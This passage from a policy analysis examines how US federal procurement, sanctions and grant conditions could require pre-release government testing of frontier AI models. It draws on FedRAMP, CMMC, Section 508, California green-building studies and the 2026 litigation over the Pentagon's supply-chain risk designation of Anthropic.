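VanRoekel, who could not give orders to cloud companies, ordered agencies to use FedRAMP whenever they approved a cloud service and to put its requirements in their contracts. The program opened in June 2012, and services that agencies were already using had two years to comply. By June 2014, FedRAMP was in principle a condition of selling cloud services to civilian agencies. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022, eleven years after the memorandum.

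Authorization is expensive for both providers and agencies. In GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), eight providers estimated that it had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, or $12.4 million in all. The estimates are hard to compare because four of the eight left out labor and contractor support. Veterans Affairs put its own cost at about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it had sponsored. Some providers also complained of slow reviews, including one that waited several months for an answer about the status of its application. Under the hold version, a delay like that would be very costly for a developer with a finished frontier model.

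Some agencies also did not follow the requirement. In late 2022, more than a decade after the memorandum, nine agencies, including GSA, which runs the program, told OMB they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization. GAO partly blamed OMB for not monitoring compliance properly.

FedRAMP's effect on other customers is uncertain, because a provider can build a separate product for the government and leave its commercial one unchanged. In *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) told the program not to encourage this. She wanted providers to put the security improvements into their main products, where every customer would benefit. Some providers were probably not doing so already, or she would have had little reason to ask, but her memorandum gives no count of the separate products.

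### Defense cybersecurity: CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Department of Defense's program for checking how well contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. Its history fits Tillipman's argument much less well.

The department created CMMC in 2019. After complaints about complexity and cost, it reviewed the scheme for nine months, cut the number of levels from five to three, and allowed more self-assessment, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Rolls Out Updated ‘CMMC 2.0’ Aimed At Addressing Complexity, Cost Concerns*. The rule that set up the program took effect in December 2024. According to Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan*, the rule that let contracting officers put CMMC in contracts followed in November 2025, six years after the department created the program. Until then, CMMC could not bind bidders.

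Even then, most companies only had to assess themselves. Certification by accredited outsiders was due to begin on 10 November 2026, and the department expected about 35% of its suppliers to need it (Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025)). But on 13 July 2026, three weeks after Tillipman's article appeared, the department suspended that phase and all later ones (WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review* (2026)). Under the old plan, every defense contract would have required some level of certification by November 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine doubts that the department will keep to that date, or that CMMC will survive in its present form (*Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026)).

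Officials' reasons for the suspension would also apply to AI testing. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* quotes the department's memo on "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" and on costs that were driving small firms and newcomers out of defense work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. A task force had 60 days to recommend changes, and the department collected comments from industry. The scheme was still on hold in the autumn, when Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reviewed 997 responses.

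Wakeman (2026) reports in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the underlying security rules still apply and contractors still have to assess themselves. The department suspended only the independent check, the part most like CAISI's testing. Tillipman had acknowledged in June that industry had narrowed CMMC and slowed it for years. The suspension makes that point more important to her argument, because it shows that a requirement can be rolled back even after it has become a rule.

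CMMC also gives suppliers little reason to change what they sell to other customers. It concerns a contractor's own network, and a company can often limit the cost by keeping the government's information in a separate part of that network.

### Accessible technology: Section 508

Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986 but provided no real way to enforce it. Congress rewrote the section in 1998, and since June 2001 people with disabilities have been able to file a complaint or sue when an agency buys technology they can't use. The purchasing rule became binding 15 years after the first version and about three years after the rewrite.

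Under Section 508, federal suppliers had to document how accessible their products were. Tillipman writes that other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents, so the federal standard spread without any rule for private buyers. There is no simple figure for what this cost, because accessibility is part of a product's design and isn't billed separately. Section 508 may also have been only one of several reasons companies changed their products, since the Americans with Disabilities Act pushed many of them to make similar changes.

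| | FedRAMP | CMMC | Section 508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it began | OMB memorandum, December 2011 | Department of Defense program, 2019 | Statute, 1986 |
| When it became binding | June 2012 for new cloud services, June 2014 for existing ones | November 2025 for self-assessment; outside certification is suspended | June 2001 |
| Time from start | Six months to two and a half years | Six years for the easier part | Fifteen years |
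| Cost to suppliers | $300,000 to $3.7 million for each of eight providers | More than $7 billion for small businesses | No comparable figure |
| Effect on products for others | Uncertain, since providers can build separate federal versions | Probably small | Large, according to Tillipman |

None of these programs began as a voluntary scheme for suppliers. VanRoekel's memorandum made FedRAMP compulsory for agencies from the start, the Department of Defense always meant to require CMMC, and Section 508 was a law. The programs are good evidence that a rule addressed to agencies can govern their suppliers, and FedRAMP shows how quickly that can happen. But they are weaker evidence that officials can penalize companies for declining a voluntary framework, which is the step that matters most for AI.

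### Green buildings in California

Tillipman infers from Section 508 that federal purchasing changed the wider market. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, measured an effect of this kind. They studied 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Some of these cities had begun to require that new municipal buildings meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private rating system for green buildings. The policies in the main comparison required nothing of private developers.

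Cities with such a policy were larger, richer and greener than the others, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the policy's effect. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities by population and by the share of Toyota Priuses among their registered cars, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 similar cities without one. They dropped the four largest cities because no other city in California was similar enough to compare.

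For each year that a policy had been in force, private developers registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification than developers in the matched cities, which Simcoe and Toffel put at a 30% increase. Registrations also rose by 12% in neighboring cities that had no policy. That makes it less likely that officials were just approving green projects faster, since a city's planning office has no authority over projects in neighboring cities.

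In a comparison of the same cities before and after adoption, the estimate for the 26 cities was still positive but too imprecise to rule out chance. The result for the larger group of 80 neighboring cities held up.

The proposed explanation is that architects saw no point in learning a new standard without customers, while developers were reluctant to use it without trained architects. City buildings gave architects their first guaranteed work under the standard. The number of LEED-accredited professionals rose by about 22% in cities with a policy, although that estimate is less certain than the one for buildings.

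AI testing has a similar problem. Few outside organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and they have little reason to hire specialists until somebody requires such tests. Federal demand could give them a reason, but the supply of testers may lag behind it. CMMC assessors remained scarce for years after the department announced that suppliers would need them.

Simcoe and Toffel also caution against applying their result where the government buys little of the product, the direct benefits are few, or the standard is already mature. Testing methods for frontier models are not mature, but federal agencies account for a far smaller share of AI sales than the 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair that came from governments. The direct benefits are also smaller, since a green building can earn its owner 3% to 5% more in rent, while a bank gains much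 less from knowing that CAISI tested a model if CAISI cannot publish what it found.

### How terms reach a developer with no federal contract

A preference in one solicitation can affect companies that have never dealt with the agency. Suppose the software firm bidding for the benefits chatbot can choose among models from four developers, and only three of those developers give the government early access. With 10 points at stake, the firm needs a good reason to build on the fourth developer's model, so that developer may lose a customer.

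To earn the 10 points, the software firm only has to choose a model that already has the credential. It doesn't need to get a promise from the developer, as it does under the flowdown in GSA's clause.

Other intermediaries have more influence. A cloud company that offers many developers' models might show its federal customers only those the government has tested, to avoid having to explain exceptions. A large integrator, which assembles products from several suppliers into one system for an agency, may hold dozens of federal contracts and prefer the same supplier terms in all of them. A reseller does little to the product, but it signs the contract and bears the False Claims Act risk. Tillipman expects such companies to protect themselves by writing federal obligations into reseller agreements and the terms on which developers provide access to their models.

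CMMC shows that a subcontract can bind a supplier to a requirement the government has dropped. After the suspension, the law firm Taft advised prime contractors to check whether their subcontracts still demanded outside assessments that the department no longer required (Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program*).

Under FedRAMP, when one authorized cloud service becomes part of another, the agency should presume that the earlier assessment of that component is adequate, according to Young. If agencies treated AI models the same way, one round of tests could cover every product built on a model. This would help testing spread, because small software firms would save money and the credential would become more valuable to the model's developer.

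This pressure depends on the customer's ability to switch models. If the fourth developer's model is much better at finding flaws in software, an integrator that sells security tools may need it too badly to insist on any conditions. The pressure is greatest where several models are about equally good, as they probably are for answering questions about disability benefits. A developer with a clear lead has the least reason to accept conditions, and its model may be the one that officials most want to test.

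### A threshold that outsiders cannot examine

The classified threshold in Trump's order makes these preferences harder to defend. The NSA can designate a model a "covered frontier model" without disclosing why, and agencies can then consider that label when they buy. Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify, and that the criteria are set without the public comment that normally accompanies federal standards. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where published criteria, public comment or reviewable records let courts and journalists check what officials decided.

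The label could also raise or lower sales. Tillipman calls it a risk label and warns against treating it as a seal of approval. An agency that wants a chatbot may see it as a reason for caution, while one that wants to find security flaws in its own network may see it as proof that the model is good at finding them. The order encourages the second reading, since it tells CISA to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

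A company that loses a federal contract can file a bid protest, a formal complaint that the agency ran the purchase unlawfully. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) hears many of these cases and normally decides within 100 days. If the company files quickly, the agency usually has to pause the contract until GAO decides. GAO can only recommend a remedy, although agencies nearly always accept it. The Court of Federal Claims, which also hears protests, can order an agency to stop the contract.

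Firm B, which lost the chatbot contract by four points, would have a strong case if the solicitation had never mentioned testing, because an agency must judge bids by the criteria it announced. Its case would also be strong if Firm A's model had gone to CAISI only after release and so did not deserve the points. Arguing that testing has nothing to do with benefits questions would be harder, because Firm B would have to raise that objection before offers were due and agencies have wide discretion over what they value.

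Suppose the solicitation gives no points to a covered model unless its developer allowed early access, and Firm B argues that the NSA was wrong to label its model at all. GAO or the court could confirm that the label exists and that the buying agency applied its own criteria correctly. They would probably go no further, because the NSA, a separate agency, did not make its decision as part of this purchase, and the order gives nobody an enforceable right to challenge it. Tillipman reaches much the same view: a protest can challenge the visible terms, the scoring and the exclusion of a bidder, but not necessarily the benchmark behind them. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle and would not end the case by itself, because GAO and the court can sometimes handle classified records.

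Under *Percipient.ai*, the developer of Firm B's model normally cannot protest at all, even if the label was the only reason Firm B lost. Congress has also barred most protests over smaller orders under certain standing contracts, though not over orders under GSA's schedule. And if an evaluator never wrote the preference down, a protester may find nothing in the record to challenge.

### Who should set the standard

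Some of the secrecy is necessary. If the government published its prompts, attack methods and scoring rules, developers could train their models to do well on the test, and hackers would learn how to attack them. A precise threshold might also reveal which attacks the government believes it cannot stop.

Tillipman accepts that the tests should be confidential but thinks the standard should be public. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method and the general meaning of each result, and that the NSA detail current threats in a classified annex. Accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing in secure facilities. A bidder would know what kind of ability had led to its model's label, and a court could compare the decision with the published standard. If one office had early access to every powerful new model, it would be an attractive target for spies and for companies seeking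 favors, and spreading the work would avoid that. But CAISI lacks the money and the legal powers for this role, so she wants Congress to provide both.

FedRAMP and CMMC both show the problems with relying on accredited assessors. FedRAMP providers told GAO that the assessors were inconsistent, and one paid about $367,000 for an assessment alone. Assessors also have an obvious conflict of interest when the company they examine pays them. Testing frontier models requires rarer skills than checking a network against a list of controls, so the assessor shortage that halted CMMC could easily be worse for AI.

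The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centers as assessors instead. These are organizations outside the civil service that work mainly for the agencies sponsoring them. The federation names MITRE's national security center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

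This would remove the conflict over fees and probably ease the shortage of staff, but it would add a step before every decision. It would also leave some power concentrated in the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers, and already pays for their work. A center might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the threshold made no sense. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the federation suggested a new center for the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry. That would make the assessor more independent of the NSA, but the laboratory would first have to be built.

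Both versions of the example clause send the model to CAISI, so neither depends on the NSA's threshold unless an agency adds it. The access version could work even if CAISI never published its methods, because anyone can check whether 30 days have passed. Under the hold version, the launch depends on when CAISI has "finished its tests", and without a published list of those tests, neither the developer nor a judge could tell whether CAISI was done.

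## What the government can do to a supplier that refuses

A developer that rejects a testing term will usually lose only the sale. But federal officials can also impose harsher sanctions, up to a formal finding that a company endangers government systems. In March 2026 the Department of Defense made that finding about Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The dispute is the best evidence of how far the government will go against an AI supplier and where judges will stop it, although it was not about pre-release testing.

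### The sanctions, from mild to severe

| Sanction | Who decides | Ground | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing an award | The official who selects the winner | Another offer is better under the announced criteria | Ask for an explanation; file a bid protest |
| Termination for convenience | Contracting officer | The government's interest; no fault needed | Claim payment for work done; a challenge normally requires proof of bad faith |
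| Termination for default | Contracting officer | The company broke the contract | Usually fix the problem first; appeal to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Finding that a bidder is not responsible | Contracting officer | Doubts about its ability, record or integrity | File a protest; a small business can ask the Small Business Administration to overrule the finding |
| Suspension | An agency's suspending official | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct | Respond after the suspension has begun |
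| Debarment | An agency's debarring official | Fraud, serious breach of contract or a similar cause | Respond within 30 days of notice; get a hearing on disputed facts |
| False Claims Act liability | A federal court, after the Justice Department or a whistleblower sues | A knowingly false statement that matters to payment | Defend itself at a full civil trial |
| Supply-chain risk designation, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of defense | Risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The statute promises no advance notice; sue afterward |
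| Supply-chain risk designation, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Head of any executive agency | Risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology the agency buys | Normally respond first, unless the agency finds the matter urgent; petition the DC Circuit |

The two kinds of termination differ mainly in who pays. If the benefits agency ends its $2 million chatbot contract for convenience when the software firm has done 40% of the work, the agency owes about $800,000 plus reasonable wind-down costs. If the agency terminates for default, it can refuse to pay for work it has not accepted and charge the firm the extra cost of a replacement. It also records the default in a database that other contracting officers check.

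A finding that a bidder isn't responsible covers only one purchase. If officials keep rejecting the same company for the same reason, a court may treat the rejections as a debarment imposed without the required process.

Suspension and debarment keep a company from getting new contracts across the government. Debarment usually lasts up to three years. Officials may use either one to protect the government but not to punish the company. In the main ruling in the Anthropic dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites a rule that also bars contractors from giving a debarred company most subcontracts above $45,000. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so a debarred developer might still reach agencies through other firms if it sold those firms the same model it sells everyone else.

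The False Claims Act applies to companies that accept a term and then lie about it, not to those that openly refuse. A court can award three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. If it counted the chatbot's full $2 million price as a loss, the damages would be $6 million. Whistleblowers get a share, so an employee who knows a certificate is false has a strong reason to report it.

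A supply-chain risk designation requires proof of a risk, not of past misconduct. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010, fearing that foreign suppliers would hide malicious code in military systems. It passed section 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Before the step against Anthropic, officials had hardly ever used such a designation against an American company. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing The Wall Street Journal, calls the step almost unprecedented.

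### Two limits on the use of Claude

Until late 2025 the military was satisfied with Anthropic's Claude models, which defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

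In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer.

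When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The threats seem unlikely to both be sincere, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

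Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have forced a cloud company to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic even if its work for the two was unrelated.

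Agencies began to comply that day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and State departments followed within days, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page risk memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, finished on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

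### The ruling in California

Hegseth had relied on both supply-chain statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Only the DC Circuit can hear a challenge under section 4713, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic took the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings to a federal trial court in San Francisco.

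Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March. Her order did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the department could still move to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the DC Circuit had ruled.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the notice and hearing that due process requires. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized the ban on commercial dealings.

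The section 3252 designation failed for other reasons too. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract.

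The technical case for the designation had largely failed by then. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and that the department had not explained why those tests would miss a poisoned one.

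Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. On a separate claim that agencies had imposed unauthorized sanctions, she ruled against nine agencies. She did not rule against five others, including Commerce and Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps. She dismissed all claims against four bodies that had not carried out the order.

### The ruling in Washington

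On 8 April, the DC Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict (order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The department reaffirmed the designation in early June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

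On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The statute covers a person who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Whether the statute applies therefore depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA quotes the opinion. On this reading, a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract can be a supply-chain risk. The majority also rejected the company's speech and due process claims.

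Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant intentional subversion by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading seems more natural, because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the list. But section 4713 says "any person" where section 3252 says "adversary", which gives the majority some support and helps explain how two courts could reach opposite results about the same company.

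Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. ABC News noted that Lin's decision remained in effect after the DC Circuit ruled.

| Measure | Ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin: retaliation for speech, and no due process | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic | Lin: no statutory authority | Blocked |
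| Section 3252 designation | Lin: outside the statute, procedurally flawed, arbitrary and unconstitutional | Blocked |
| Section 4713 designation | DC Circuit: lawful, by two votes to one | In force |

Contractors and subcontractors therefore still cannot use Claude on the defense contracts that the section 4713 designation covers. Civilian agencies may use it, and military contractors may use it in unrelated work.

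On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full DC Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it reversed panels that had sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, since full rehearings are rare. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

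### Moves toward using Anthropic again

Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models back almost at once. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its new Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. On 7 April it announced a program to use Mythos to defend software, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together.

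Around the same time, according to news reports Lin cited, OMB began preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA started deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which was telling the DC Circuit that Anthropic's products were a security risk. In late August, Lin wrote that officials were still discussing joint work on Mythos in sensitive areas. The government did not explain to her why it was seeking such work with a company it called an intolerable risk.

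These moves were not a full restoration, because the department kept its designation and defended it in court. But they suggest that officials find it hard to avoid a supplier whose model they need. A developer with a weaker product could not count on the same treatment.

### A general policy: NSPM-11

In June 2026 Trump adopted a broader policy in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It directs the government to terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. The policy also covers subcontracts, and a waiver can last up to one year.

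Under NSPM-11, officials don't need to find a risk of sabotage, as they do for a supply-chain designation, but one refusal should not be enough because the conduct must be repeated. The reference to subcontracts matters for AI developers that sell through other firms. The government cannot terminate a contract it did not sign, so in practice it would have to press the prime contractor to replace the developer's model.

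A waiver under NSPM-11 allows for the time it takes to replace a model. It could give an agency a year to find and test a replacement, twice as long as the six months Trump gave the Department of Defense to remove Claude.

A presidential memorandum cannot change a contract or a statute. An agency would still need a ground for termination, although in most cases it could terminate for convenience. The memorandum also wouldn't protect an agency that used it to punish criticism. Lin had already blocked Trump's order in March for that reason. A refusal to allow testing would fall under NSPM-11 only if it went against one of the memorandum's policies.

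### If a company refuses the example clause

Anthropic had not refused testing. It had shared models with CAISI under an agreement since 2024, and the Department of Defense tested Claude before using it. So no court has decided what the government may do to a company that declines pre-release testing, but the rules and the two rulings support some fairly clear answers.

If the developer refuses to sign, the agency can buy from someone else, provided the clause is lawful. It can also let an existing contract expire or terminate it for convenience. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. The agency cannot terminate for default, because the developer has broken no promise, and it cannot use the False Claims Act. Debarment would probably be unlawful, because refusing one term does not show that a company is dishonest or unreliable, and debarring it to change its mind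 would be punishment.

The government has more remedies once a company signs a contract. If the company promises CAISI 30 days of early access to its next model and provides only 10, the agency could terminate the contract for default, and repeated breaches could justify debarment. If the company had certified in its invoices that it was complying, it could also face a False Claims Act suit, though the government would need to prove that the company knew the statement was false and that early access mattered to the government's decision to pay.

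However, ordinary damages would be small. The benefits agency still has a working chatbot, so it would struggle to prove a loss from the missing 20 days. The contract could fix a sum for each late day, but courts enforce such sums only as a reasonable estimate of harm, not as a penalty. This is a serious weakness in the hold version, because a developer may launch early and pay the damages if it expects to earn far more from the launch than it would lose on the contract. The agency cannot take back a model that the public already has.

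The sanctions may also fall on the wrong company. If a software firm sells the chatbot and the developer withholds the next model, the software firm defaults. The government could suspend or debar the developer only for the developer's own misconduct, such as giving the software firm a false attestation.

The government could most easily justify a supply-chain designation if a supplier refused to let an agency test the model the agency was installing. Lin relied on the department's tests when she dismissed the fear of hidden sabotage, and a company that blocked such tests could not use them in its defense. Under the DC Circuit's reading, officials could also argue that terms of service forbidding attempts to bypass safeguards "deny" the agency a use of the product.

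The example clause is different because it concerns a model that isn't in any government system. Lin pointed out that the department decides when to install a new version, so it can decline to install an untested one, which answers most of the security concern. Refusing to give CAISI a future model does not change how the current one works, so even the majority's broad definition of "manipulate" would need to be much broader to cover the refusal. A designation on this ground would probably be unlawful, but the judges' deference to the Department of Defense makes the result uncertain. A benefits agency that used section 4713 itself could expect much less deference, and it would have to defend the designation in the same court.

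### Why an unlawful threat can still work

Anthropic got its first court order 27 days after Trump's post and its final judgment after six months. Customers reacted much faster, with more than a hundred businesses contacting the company about the risks of dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told Lin that their members were losing contracts, redesigning products and worrying that officials might treat them as they had treated Anthropic.

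A favorable ruling may not fully reassure those customers. Lin noted that the Department of Defense has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly enforce Hegseth's ban by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it. A decision not to renew leaves much less evidence than a social media post. A software firm choosing between two similar models might therefore avoid the developer in dispute with the government, even if it expected that developer to win in court.

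The threat of sanctions would probably work better for getting early access than it did for removing limits on use. Anthropic considered its two limits part of the reason the company existed, and it refused to drop them even though it expected the sanctions to cost it billions of dollars. Giving CAISI a model for 30 days is a much smaller concession, especially for a developer that already does so voluntarily. Most companies would rather agree than spend six months in court. A hold with no end date is a heavier burden, and a developer in a close race might fight it.

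Threats could also damage existing cooperation, since an angry developer could withdraw from its agreement with CAISI. Anthropic did not withdraw, and within about five weeks of the designation it was briefing officials about an unreleased model while suing the government.

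## Conditions on grants and other federal support

The government also provides money, computing time and the use of its land, and can attach conditions to this support as it does to purchases. A testing condition on a grant would avoid many procurement rules. But frontier developers get little federal support of this kind, and since 2025 courts have repeatedly stopped agencies from adding grant conditions that Congress did not authorize.

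### How a grant differs from a purchase

A 1977 law, the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act, distinguishes procurement contracts from grants and cooperative agreements by their main purpose. An agency signs a procurement contract when it wants goods or services for the government's own use. It makes a grant when it wants to support work that benefits the public, or a cooperative agreement if its own staff will be substantially involved. A benefits agency would buy a chatbot under a contract, but would use a grant to pay a university to study how chatbots mislead people about disability benefits.

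The FAR and the competition law don't govern grants, and a losing applicant normally can't file a bid protest. A president also can't use the Procurement Act to support a grant condition, because that act is about purchasing. OMB's separate rules for grants let an agency withhold payments, refuse to cover costs or end the award when a recipient breaks a condition. In August 2025 Trump told OMB to let agencies end discretionary grants (those whose recipients the agency chooses) for convenience, as they can with contracts.

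The main advantage of using grants to get models tested before release is that the agency can openly pursue public safety. An agency buying a chatbot has to explain how testing an unreleased model helps it get a good product, but an agency making grants does not need that explanation if Congress created the program to make AI safer.

### Which support reaches frontier developers

Research grants go mainly to universities, and AI companies themselves provide some of the support for AI researchers. When the National Science Foundation opened a pilot program in January 2024 to give academics access to AI resources, Nvidia offered $30 million worth of technology and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits.

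The Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, works in a similar way. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The agreements are mostly promises to collaborate, and they bring the companies' models into the national laboratories. The department also announced more than $320 million for the mission that month, mainly for projects led by laboratories and universities.

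Subsidies for chip factories are far larger. Congress provided $39 billion in the CHIPS Act of 2022, and the Commerce Department awarded up to $7.86 billion to Intel and up to $6.6 billion to TSMC. But these companies make chips, so they have no frontier models to submit for testing. The department could ask them to demand testing from their customers, but the link between the subsidies and that testing is about as remote as the one between the insurer's hiring and the government's costs in *Liberty Mutual*.

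A frontier developer is more likely to want land or computing. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centers. The companies are expected to pay for construction and power, so they mainly gain a large site and perhaps faster permits. The national laboratories' supercomputers are free for research that the users publish, but a company doing proprietary work normally pays the full cost. A developer that wants to keep its model's design secret would therefore have no subsidy to lose.

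The CHIPS Act and Trump's orders on data centers and the Genesis Mission contain no requirement for pre-release testing. President Biden came closest to imposing one in January 2025, with an order on leasing federal land for AI data centers. The order would have required developers on those sites to cooperate with the US AI Safety Institute in evaluating the national security risks of their models. Trump revoked it six months later, before anyone had built a data center under it.

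### The Supreme Court's limits on spending conditions

The Court developed its limits on funding conditions in disputes about money for states. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities relied on a federal funding law that listed their rights, including treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court compared federal funding to a contract, in which a state can accept only terms it knows about, so Congress must state a condition unambiguously. The justices doubted that Congress had meant to impose such an expensive duty in return for the $1.6 million Pennsylvania received in 1976.

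In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, had challenged the law. The Court also set out the tests that judges still use for such conditions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building highways. She would have let Congress specify how states spend the money, but not use it to regulate something else.

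In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found a spending condition coercive for the first time. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, to more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, typically more than 10% of its budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget. The Court has not said where between these two figures pressure becomes coercion.

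| Test | What it requires | Does it protect a private recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| General welfare | The spending serves a public purpose | Yes, but courts nearly always defer to Congress |
| Clear notice | The recipient can tell what it is agreeing to | Largely |
| Relation to the program | The condition bears on what the money is for | Uncertain, unless the condition burdens a constitutional right |
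| No independent bar | The condition does not violate another part of the Constitution | Yes, including the recipient's own rights |
| No coercion | The recipient has a real choice | No, only states |

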